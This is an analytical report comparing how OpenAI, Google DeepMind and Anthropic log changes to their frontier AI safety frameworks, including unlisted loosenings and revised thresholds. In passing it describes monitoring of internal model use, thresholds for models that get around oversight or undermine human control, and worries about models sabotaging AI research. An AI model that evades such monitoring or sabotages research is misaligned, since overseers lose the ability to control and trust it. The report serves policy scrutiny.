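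The post also says that detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious kind of alert, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. This procedure depends on people reacting quickly under pressure, which a safety drill could test. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. No single item in the 2025 log gives all four of the old practice, the new practice, the reason for the change and its cost.

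OpenAI applied the definition from version 2 when it named Astra its first Critical model on September 1. In the post announcing this, OpenAI also said that safeguards for a model with Astra's cyber capabilities must prevent attackers from using it to break into well-defended critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The second requirement applies inside the company as well as after release.

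The post states these aims but lists no controls or passing scores for them. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not give the rate a Critical model would have to reach. The 2025 framework, by contrast, has several pages of example safeguards and tests for the High level.

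It is also unclear how OpenAI applied its rule that development must halt until it has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra in August, but some training continued under the stricter controls. It may have regarded those controls as the required standard, or it may have thought the rule did not apply before September 1, when it classed the model as Critical. OpenAI could have clarified this by publishing a revised framework with a log entry.

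The posts continued into the autumn. When OpenAI released Astra, it again described the model as Critical "under our Preparedness Framework". On November 5 it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the previous model in that line was rated only High, and OpenAI released the new one to a small group of vetted customers.

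OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives the fullest account of the new practices. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The term "safety case" doesn't appear in version 2 of the framework.

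Announcing changes this way can leave it unclear whether a rule has changed. In the November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but version 2 makes the group responsible for reviewing the reports on every deployment that the framework covers. The new wording may be loose drafting, or it may describe a weaker role for the group. The post doesn't mention a change to the rule, and there is no updated log.

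At the end of November OpenAI published an essay on limits to AI development. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay proposed that all frontier companies should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI favoured basing these thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it treats as the nearest thing to a model's IQ. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework instead concern specific dangers. But the essay proposed shared standards, and the newspaper's account doesn't mention a revision of OpenAI's own framework.

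OpenAI seems not to have published a version of its framework later than 2, or a change note for one, by the start of December 2026. By then it had rated two models Critical, although it had expected to update the framework before the first. Its posts were often candid about what had gone wrong, but readers have to work out which statements are standing rules and which describe what the company was doing that month. They also have to find the posts. In early November the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page were a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, and a report on community safety and protections for teenagers.

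### Google DeepMind's version lists

Google DeepMind has published new versions of its framework more often than OpenAI but has recorded the changes in less detail. Version 3.0, from September 2025, ends with a section headed "Past Updates and Changes". The section gives the numbers and dates of versions 1.0 and 2.0 and links to the old documents, but does not describe what changed.

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind used the same heading for its first real list, which has six lines, all about the new version.

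The first line introduces Tracked Capability Levels, the tier below the critical levels, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Despite the plural, the framework defines only one such level for these risks, covering models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attack. Google DeepMind must assess the remaining risk before it releases such a model externally, though it requires a safety case only at the critical level. This tightened the policy because the company's duties now begin earlier.

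The next line concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called its approach "illustrative only" and had no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 combines misalignment with the risks of AI research and sets a tracked level for models that might be able to get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches that level, the company must carry out periodic risk assessments. The line describes the old approach as "exploratory" but doesn't explain what happened to the individual thresholds in the old section.

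The third line raises the recommended security to "Security Level 2+" for models that reach the critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It is the only line that states a purpose, which is to protect the models against non-state attackers and insiders. The old level, on a scale from the research institute RAND, was 2, as a reader could probably guess from the plus sign. The extra measures may include insider-threat teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The change tightened the framework, but Google DeepMind can still decide that a lower level of security is adequate.

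The remaining lines are much less informative. One reads "more detail on our risk management process". Version 3.0 described three steps in assessing a risk, and version 3.1 describes five, adding separate assessments of the danger before and after safeguards. Readers can't tell from the line whether the longer description changed any rules.

Another line accurately notes a description of Google DeepMind's internal governance, but that description is only three sentences long and gives little detail. The company writes that it has clearly defined responsibilities, procedures for escalating problems, and legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it doesn't name a committee or an officer.

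The last line records a new glossary, and some of its definitions help determine when the rules apply. For example, the company must review "high-risk internal deployments" before they go ahead, and the glossary defines these as uses by Google employees that could enable severe threats, such as automating AI research.

### Google DeepMind's posts

Google DeepMind explained versions 2.0 and 3.0 on its blog rather than in the framework documents. It announced version 2.0 in a February 2025 post, and neither of its later change lists describes that revision. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) listed the main changes in version 3.0 as a threshold for harmful manipulation, a broader approach to misalignment and a sharper process for assessing risk.

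The 3.0 post is far more useful than the dates in the framework because, on misalignment, it describes the previous approach, the new one and the reason for the change. The post explains that Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments because models able to speed up AI research could be dangerous even inside the company. The section on risk assessment is vaguer. It says that Google DeepMind "sharpened" the definitions of the critical levels, but doesn't specify which definitions changed or whether a model would now reach those levels earlier or later than before.

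For version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a two-sentence section to its September 2025 post instead of writing a new one. The post now carries the note "Updated April 17, 2026". One sentence announces the tracked levels in "certain domains", and the other mentions more detail on risk management. The section does not mention the higher security level, the merged misalignment domain, the governance section or the glossary.

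The added section, unlike the six-line list, gives a reason for the change. Flynn and colleagues write that the tracked levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. As with OpenAI's log and post, a reader needs both texts to learn what changed and why.

People who read the post in September 2025 had no obvious reason to return to it when it was edited seven months later. The rest of the page still describes version 3.0 as the new framework. For example, it refers to reviews of large-scale internal deployments, while version 3.1 refers to reviews of high-risk ones. The update note at the top gives the date but doesn't identify the outdated parts of the page.

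### What readers can learn without the old version

The table compares the main notes by what they offer someone who has not opened the previous text.

| Change note | What is new | What the company dropped or replaced | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's log, April 2025 | Twelve items | Persuasion, the tracked status of nuclear risks, two risk levels, a testing method, safety drills | For most of the removals |
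| OpenAI's post, April 2025 | Six main points | Persuasion, the old name of the Capabilities Report | For some changes |
| OpenAI's post, August 18, 2026 | New security, monitoring and alignment practices | The limits of its earlier monitoring | Yes, with the cost of monitoring |
| Google DeepMind's list in version 3.0 | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Google DeepMind's post on version 3.0 | Three main changes | The earlier approach to misalignment | For some changes |
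| Google DeepMind's list in version 3.1 | Six lines | The exploratory approach to misalignment | A purpose for the security change |
| Google DeepMind's addition on version 3.1 | Tracked levels, more detail on process | Nothing | For the tracked levels |

OpenAI's log is the best of the lists because it includes things the company stopped doing. Google DeepMind's six lines begin with "introduced", "incorporated", "outlined" or "included", and none records a removal. Even an accurate list of this kind can give readers the impression that the framework only grows.

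Even OpenAI's log rarely includes the old rule. It records that persuasion was once a tracked risk, but not what a model had to do to reach High or Critical in that category. Anthropic's entry for version 2.0 of its RSP is more helpful because it often gives the old requirement, including figures such as the three-month interval between assessments.

Google DeepMind's list in version 3.1 links to all three earlier versions, so a reader can check the six lines against version 3.0. OpenAI's log links only to the Model Spec and a report on misuse of its products, and not to the beta.

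## Changes that the notes left out

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both changed rules without listing the changes in their notes. Anthropic's log is more complete, but it is unclear whether one promise disappeared from the RSP before the log recorded that it had ended. Readers have to compare the old and new versions to find unlisted changes.

### How to compare two versions

The method takes patience but little expertise. The reader looks for each rule of the old version in the new one, then checks the new version against the old one to find additions. They list any difference that could affect what the company has to do and ignore differences of style.

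The reader then checks the change notes for each difference and marks it "listed" if a note makes clear which rule changed, "broad phrase" if a note covers the subject but not what happened to the rule, and "absent" if no note covers the subject.

Identifying changes that the notes left out takes judgement. Companies move rules between sections, so a sentence that seems to be missing may have a counterpart elsewhere in the new version. Other differences are hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's summary of when a risk is acceptable required safeguards to bring the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk" in version 3.0, and to "an acceptable level" in version 3.1. The change could make the test stricter or looser, or it could be only stylistic.

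### The tests of fine-tuned models

The best-known unlisted change concerns fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow set of examples. To estimate the worst a model could do, a company can fine-tune a copy to be as good as possible at a dangerous task and then test it.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised as a general rule to run its tests not only on base models with carefully written prompts, "but also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". The fine-tuned versions would have no safeguards.

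In version 2, OpenAI promises to test with the most powerful settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. It adds that testers should adjust these measures to the access that outsiders will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Finetuning thus went from a rule for all models to an example for models with released weights, and OpenAI does not release the weights of most of its models.

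The closest item in the log is about testing. In it, OpenAI promises "more detail" and says it will consider "a range of techniques". It doesn't mention fine-tuning, and someone who read only this item would expect the testing to have become more thorough. The change is therefore marked "broad phrase", though a stricter reader would call it absent.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, almost immediately accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He also said he was happy overall to see an update, which had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required. The article contains no reply from OpenAI to his accusation.

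OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the narrower rule. Its tests are supposed to match what an attacker could get from a model, and an attacker who can only type questions into ChatGPT can't retrain it. OpenAI also says that opening a model to fine-tuning can bring it back under the framework. But thieves might steal the weights of a model OpenAI never meant to release, and testing a fine-tuned copy would show what they could do with them.

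OpenAI describes any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, replies that the tests are meant to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI could get one by adding a safety buffer to its results. Version 2 does not mention such a buffer. Fine-tuning would not have provided a true upper bound, but it would have brought the tests closer to one.

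It is doubtful whether OpenAI ever followed the old rule. While the beta was still in force, Adler praised OpenAI in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* as the only company that had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. But he found limited evidence that it was doing so. Stein-Perlman says that OpenAI "ignored" that part of the promise.

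The edit may therefore have brought the text closer to OpenAI's practice. It still mattered, because outsiders could hold the company to the old wording, as Adler's earlier criticism did.

OpenAI has applied the narrower rule at least once. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, it fine-tuned the model to test whether an attacker could push it past the framework's thresholds. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval.

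### Other gaps in OpenAI's log

thezvi warned his readers: "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete." He was right. A comparison of the beta with version 2 turns up at least twelve more differences that the log leaves out or covers only with a broad phrase.

| Subject | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 | In the log | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of tests | Continual, including at every doubling of effective compute | Before each covered deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | Absent | Looser |
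| Outside checks | Independent auditors check test results and safeguards | Third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it | Absent | Looser |
| Unforeseen dangers | A standing search for "unknown unknowns" | Periodic review of the categories | Absent | Looser |
| Changes to the framework | A written case with evidence for and against | A review and recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group | Absent | Looser |
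| Regular review | No fixed interval | At least once a year | Absent | Tighter |
| Internal reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, leadership and board | Before each covered deployment, to the advisory group | Broad phrase | Looser |
| Board oversight | Board receives documents without asking | Board committee can require reports | Broad phrase | Looser |
| Release limit | No release above "medium" risk after safeguards | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Broad phrase | Disputed |
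| Biological and chemical thresholds | More triggers, no fixed baseline | Fewer triggers, measured against the tools of 2021 | Broad phrase | Mixed |
| Critical threshold for AI research | Fully autonomous research | A superhuman researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 speed | Broad phrase | Looser |
| Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Exploits across all software projects | Exploits in many hardened critical systems | Broad phrase | Tighter |
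| Misaligned models | One sentence, on Critical models | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of models that are High in cybersecurity | Broad phrase | Tighter |

The most serious omission is probably the change to outside checks. In the beta, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. Version 2 calls for outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a deployment needs it and good testers are available. Stein-Perlman calls the new wording "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. An honest change log would still have told readers that the commitment was gone.

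OpenAI also dropped a safeguard on revisions to the framework. Under the beta, a team that wanted to revise the text had to propose new wording and summarize the evidence for and against the change. In version 2, the Safety Advisory Group only has to review a proposal and make a recommendation. The beta's written proposals were internal, so outsiders may never have seen one, but they would have given whoever wrote a change log a list of changes and reasons to work from.

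The release limit is a harder case because the log records the removal of the "low" and "medium" levels, but not that "medium" set the limit. OpenAI explains in the log that the two levels played no part in its day-to-day work. Yet in the beta, "medium" was the highest level of risk at which OpenAI could release a model after applying safeguards. Goldman and Kahn reported the old limit. thezvi calls the new rules "a rather large retreat on the commitments", but concludes that little has changed in practice. Under both versions, OpenAI may release a dangerous model once it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

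The log includes new general definitions of the High and Critical thresholds but omits OpenAI's changes to the specific tests in each category. In biology and chemistry, a model used to reach High if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one, which OpenAI regarded as an early sign of catastrophic threats. Version 2 drops that trigger. It also drops a Critical trigger for models that would help anyone at all make a known weapon, so such a model would now count only as High.

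OpenAI now measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as ordinary tools improve. thezvi thinks the new biological and chemical thresholds are stronger and make more sense, but the dropped triggers are a reason to doubt that they are stronger.

OpenAI clearly raised its Critical threshold for AI research. Under the beta, a model met the threshold if it could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. thezvi points out that at that pace, OpenAI could be three generations further on before it knew that a model had met the second test. He adds that he has heard this test is only a backstop. In a boxed note, OpenAI explains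 that it divided the old model autonomy category, but doesn't mention raising this threshold.

One test for the Critical cybersecurity threshold became easier to meet. The beta required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could do. Version 2 requires this only for many hardened, critical systems. OpenAI used the Version 2 wording when it classed Astra as Critical in September 2026, so the unlisted edit may have brought that decision forward. It may also have made no difference, because both versions include an identically worded alternative test for Critical, on planning and carrying out new kinds of attack. thezvi considers the cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged.

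OpenAI even failed to mention what Stein-Perlman considers one of the main improvements. The beta had one sentence on the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions. Version 2 has several pages on safeguards against this, and it requires them even for large-scale internal use if a model reaches High in cybersecurity. The log's only reference to this is the phrase "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". Stein-Perlman considers the safeguards weak and poorly specified, but much better than nothing.

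Comparing versions can also clarify a change that the log does list. OpenAI wrote in the log that it would "deprioritize" safety drills but didn't explain what they were. In the beta, it described them as rehearsals of its response to fast-moving emergencies, including how well that response would hold up under pressure from the company's own business and culture. OpenAI recommended holding them at least once a year.

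### Google DeepMind's omissions

Google DeepMind's six-line list for version 3.1 omits at least two changes. One is to the company's promise in version 3.0 that the framework "will be updated" at least once a year, which now says that the framework "will be reviewed". A review need not lead to any changes. The new wording has made no practical difference so far, because the first four versions appeared less than nine months apart. An annual update that changed nothing important would be no better than a review, but outsiders could check the old promise more easily.

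Version 3.1 also dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. In Version 3.0's exploratory section on misalignment, Level 1 covered models that could get around basic oversight, and Level 2 covered models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs. Version 3.1 replaced Level 1 with a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) but did not replace Level 2. The list's line on misalignment does not mention the removal.

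Dropping the misalignment levels did not remove any firm obligation, since they were only illustrative. But Level 2 covered the possibility that monitoring might one day fail, and the framework no longer has a threshold for that.

Other changes fall under a single line in the list, "more detail on our risk management process". Several rules changed, which a reader would not expect from that line.

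Google DeepMind loosened its rule on when it must reassess a model that it has already released. Under version 3.0 of its framework, it would carry out a new risk assessment if a later version of the model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, because such a change might undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Under version 3.1, it must reassess a later version only if the model has improved materially and the company also believes that the improvement could undermine those reasons. The company can now find a material improvement and still decide against a full assessment, and it may run lighter tests to help it decide.

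A footnote lets Google DeepMind skip the assessment for low-risk external releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The corresponding section of version 3.0 has no such exemption. The exemption seems sensible for very small releases, but the framework doesn't specify how many testers count as a small number.

Google DeepMind also gave itself more freedom to change alert thresholds, the test results that warn that a model may be approaching a critical level. In version 3.0, if a model set off an alert but was still far from the critical level, the response might include extra checks. In version 3.1, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Google DeepMind says the purpose is to keep the safety buffer appropriate, and an alert that goes off too early is of little use. But the company should tell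 readers that it can move a threshold after a model has reached it.

One change under the same line of the list tightened the framework. In version 3.0, a model that had reached a critical level posed an acceptable risk if, "for example", certain conditions held. Google DeepMind deleted "for example" in version 3.1, so the conditions now read as requirements, though the company may still decide that a lower level of security is adequate. The company also extended the purpose of its security measures from preventing the theft of model weights to preventing unauthorised changes to them as well. The list mentions the higher security level but not this second purpose.

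The switch from "large scale" to "high-risk" internal deployment is harder to classify, because the list mentions the new glossary but not its definition of the new term. A dangerous use by a small team now requires a review, while a harmless use by thousands of employees may not.

The earlier revisions are worse documented. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By version 3.0 it had dropped both figures and tied tests to events such as the end of a training run. Version 3.0 also dropped a threshold for models that could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, leaving one for models that help people carry them out. Neither of the company's two lists includes these changes. The closest it came was saying, in its post on version 3.0, that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its critical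 levels.

### Anthropic's promise to define tests in advance

In its first RSP, Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 models, so that it would know what to look for at the next level of danger before it built models that might be close to it. In the log for version 2.1, in March 2025, the company disclosed that it would not keep this promise.

It is less clear when the promise ended. Version 2.0, published five and a half months before version 2.1, redefined the safety levels on which the promise was based, but none of the eleven items in its log entry mentions the promise. If version 2.0 had already removed the promise, the version 2.1 entry was a late correction; otherwise, Anthropic reported the change on time. A redline would show which happened, but Anthropic published none for either version.

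The method is of little use for version 3.0 because the log describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite, a phrase broad enough to cover almost every change. For example, a reader can't learn from the two-sentence entry when Anthropic first allowed itself to publish changes on the day they take effect. This is rarely a problem where Anthropic supplies a redline, which shows the changes directly.

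### Whether an omission shows intent

OpenAI says its log covers only "key changes", and neither it nor Google DeepMind has promised a complete list. Anthropic has promised one, so it has less excuse for any omission.

OpenAI's list of key changes included the end of its safety drills, which it had only recommended holding each year, but left out the end of its promise of independent audits. Dropping the audit promise seems at least as important, so the word "key" does not fully explain what OpenAI chose to list.

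The omissions do not all favour OpenAI, however. Of the thirteen changes to its framework described above, eight loosened the rules, three tightened them, and two were mixed or disputed. A company trying to make itself look good would hardly have left out its new safeguards against misaligned models or its promise of an annual review. OpenAI had also reorganised the whole document, and it may have written the log from the new text without checking what had happened to each old promise. If OpenAI had never tested fine-tuned models or arranged the audits, dropping those promises may not have seemed like a change.

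Adler's word "quietly" therefore accurately describes how the change happened, but the texts alone can't show a motive.

The effect on readers is the same either way. Goldman and Kahn published their article the day after version 2 came out, with a headline about persuasion, a change OpenAI had listed. The article mentions the change to the fine-tuning tests in one sentence in the middle, and only because a former employee had spotted it. It doesn't mention the audits, although it quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology on the danger of companies downgrading risks just as their models approach them.

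### Who does the checking

Individuals do most of the checking, reading both versions in their own time. They tend to look for the subjects they already care about. Stein-Perlman caught the changes to fine-tuning and audits, and a weaker emphasis on forecasting future models' capabilities. He did not mention the end of the monthly reports, the test at every doubling of compute, or the written case for changing the framework.

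Such readers also disagree about the changes they find. thezvi regrets the removal of the "unknown unknowns" category because it covered dangers that OpenAI hadn't yet identified. Stein-Perlman is glad it is gone, since he thinks it never made sense and OpenAI ignored it. People who relied on the change log would not have known that the category had been removed.

Automated trackers are more regular. They save copies of a web page and report any difference between them. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the July 18 and July 21, 2026 copies of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework. It found that OpenAI had replaced a link to an article about teenagers with a link to one about long-running models, and correctly rated the change as low in severity.

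This approach works well for small edits to a page that stays at one address, but badly for a revision like version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published as a new file with a new structure. A program comparing it with the beta would mark nearly every line as different, and a person would still have to work out which promises were still in it. Anyone who follows changes to AI companies' policies, including the watchdog group the Midas Project, faces the same problem.

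Archives preserve old versions, but their copies may be incomplete. AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, holds an unofficial plain-text copy of OpenAI's beta, with a warning that the copy may omit footnotes and tables. The beta defines all its risk levels in tables. Anthropic loosened its security standard in version 2.2 by amending a footnote, and Google DeepMind's exemption for trusted testers is also in a footnote.

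## How the notes describe changes that loosen a commitment

A company can list a loosened rule and still mislead readers by how it describes the change. Anthropic and OpenAI tend to choose mild words. Calling a change "minor" gives an opinion about its size, but "clarify" is a stronger claim because it implies that only the wording has changed. In the note on version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it had revised a weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". This gives a purpose but not whether more or fewer models would now reach the threshold.

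Some clarifications only make an existing rule clearer. Anthropic stated in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy that where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the passage in the next update. A clarification can therefore record how the company was already reading its own rule. But outsiders can argue for the stricter reading of an ambiguous rule, and they lose that argument when the company writes the looser reading into the policy, even if nobody inside the company ever read the rule any other way.

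### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing model weights. The attackers it lists include "internal employees", but a footnote limits who that covers. Before May 2025, the footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, Anthropic changed the exclusion to "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", so an insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised now falls outside the standard.

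Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. A basic insider has neither kind of access. A junior engineer who can ask for a few hours on such a system therefore counts as sophisticated, and the standard no longer requires Anthropic to be able to stop that engineer from taking the weights.

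On its web page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". About a week after the change took effect, the company activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. He also doubted that the change was small, because outsiders don't know how many employees can access systems that process model weights, and Anthropic had not explained which systems those are.

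Anthropic defended the change in its log by arguing that the danger from biological and similar weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. Anthropic therefore held that the few employees who might be able to steal a model do not change the risk much. For models that can automate AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the models themselves, which does not depend on anyone stealing them.

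The argument about weapons is plausible but incomplete. A single thief who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it could not take back the weights. The argument about AI research fits badly with the rest of the policy. If theft hardly matters for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it is odd that version 2.2 still required the ASL-3 security standard for them.

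The timing matters because, if Anthropic had missed the standard, version 2.2 would have required it to find interim measures giving the same assurance. If it could not, it would have had to delete the weights, and it could not have trained models of similar ability until it met the standard. Anthropic expected this to be rare. Still, the range of attackers the standard covered helped determine whether the company could continue without interruption.

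None of this proves that Anthropic would have failed the earlier version. A company about to apply a rule for the first time is likely to notice passages it thinks are too broad. The main text also already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, including by compromising insiders, so the change for state-compromised employees was probably slight. The change mainly loosened the commitment for employees acting on their own or for a criminal group. Anthropic could have addressed suspicion about the timing by mentioning the coming activation in either note, but it did not.

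### Version 3.1 on the web page and in the log

Anthropic described version 3.1 differently on its web page and in its change log. On the web page, it announced "two minor updates" and said that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. In the log, it listed three changes and called them "mostly clarificatory", but wrote that the change to the AI research threshold "involves some substantive changes".

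The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, since a change can be substantive without being significant. But someone who read only the web page would not learn that Anthropic considered any part of the revision substantive.

The change missing from the web page concerns how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), staff who did not write a report review it and comment. Their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before those two approve the report, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the log for 3.1, Anthropic named the subject but didn't explain what changed, so readers must open the redline to find out whether the feedback now has more influence or less.

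The mild label on the third change is accurate. In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delaying development in certain situations involving competitors, and a reader might have concluded that it would pause only in those situations. Version 3.1 makes explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should. Anthropic was always free to do so, and the new sentence adds no obligation.

### Three wordings of the AI research threshold

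In version 2.2, Anthropic tied the higher of its two AI research thresholds to effective compute. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were equivalent to another 2.8-fold increase, and improvements made after training were equivalent to another threefold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year. Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed if it observed or projected two years of such progress in one year, roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

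In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the arithmetic from the threshold. A model would cross it if Anthropic determined that the model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could not tell whether "progress" meant advances in what AI systems can do or the productivity of the people who build them.

Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic gave two ways to cross. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, for which two conditions must hold:

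- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

A footnote illustrates the doubling. If computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double that rate would bring two ninefold increases, or 81-fold growth. Anthropic added that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double progress.

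In version 3.4, released in July, Anthropic changed both conditions for dramatic acceleration. The rate must now also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The trend must now seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could lead" to it.

The invented cases below show what would count under each wording. Progress is measured in points a year, on a scale where a steady exponential trend gains the same number of points each year. The average for 2018–2024 is 10 points a year. Where progress has doubled, the table assumes that AI is the main cause and that further acceleration is likely.

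| Case | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles to 20 points, and would be 10 without AI | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Progress is 20 points and would be 10 without AI, but it once ran at 15 for three model generations before AI helped much | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Progress stays at 10 points, but would have slowed to 5 without AI | Not crossed | Crossed, on a literal reading | Not crossed |
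| Researchers become twice as productive, but progress rises only to 13 points | Crossed only if "progress" meant productivity | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Models could replace the whole research staff at three times the cost | Probably crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

The change from 3.0 to 3.1 made the definition harder to meet in one way and easier in another. Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading, which was easier to meet, so the "clearer definition" raised the bar for anyone who had understood the rule that way. But Anthropic also added the route through replacing staff, and it replaced a fixed historical baseline with an estimate of how fast the field would be moving without AI. If other sources of progress are running out, the new baseline is lower than the old one and easier to double. The phrase "neither of which significantly change the substance" is hard to defend, while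 "some substantive changes" is fair, though Anthropic did not list those changes in the log.

The July rewording made the threshold harder to cross. Anything that crosses it under version 3.4 would also have crossed it under 3.1, but some things that would have crossed it under 3.1 no longer do. Anthropic calls the change a revision and never writes that it raised the threshold. In the log, it does describe the case it had in mind, the third row of the table, in which overall progress is constant or slowing but much faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic writes that it would not consider the threshold crossed in that case, because there would be good reason to expect a steady trend. It explains that the threshold is supposed to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace.

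This is a sensible account of what the threshold is for, but the same row of the policy still describes AI systems that can "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. A company whose progress would halve without its models surely has such systems, whether or not the overall trend is speeding up, so the test for crossing the threshold is now narrower than the danger the row describes.

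Several duties apply only to models that cross the threshold, including the compulsory external reviews of Risk Reports. Under Anthropic's policy since version 3.0, the same is true of its commitments to delay development if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures. Raising the threshold postpones all of these duties.

### The November 2026 determination

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the threshold through the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. In the first amendment, on November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. A day before the second amendment,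 in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

The two documents are compatible because of the words "observe or expect". Anthropic has crossed the threshold by forecasting a doubling, without having a model that could replace its researchers. The phrase was not in version 3.0, where the test was whether "a model" could compress two years into one, and a forecast about future models would have been hard to fit into that test. Anthropic probably made it easier to declare the threshold crossed by restoring the idea of a projection from version 2.2, and in this respect the "mostly clarificatory" April revision tightened the commitment.

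News reports later that month described the same event less precisely. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP just before the listing, but did not specify which part. Techkoll is a Swedish news site whose articles are written by AI and checked by an editor, so it is weak evidence by itself. However, the article also cites the research administration body CASRAI on the change in the filings from "may imminently meet" to "has met", and Zinner quotes the filing directly. The part in question is almost certainly the AI research threshold.

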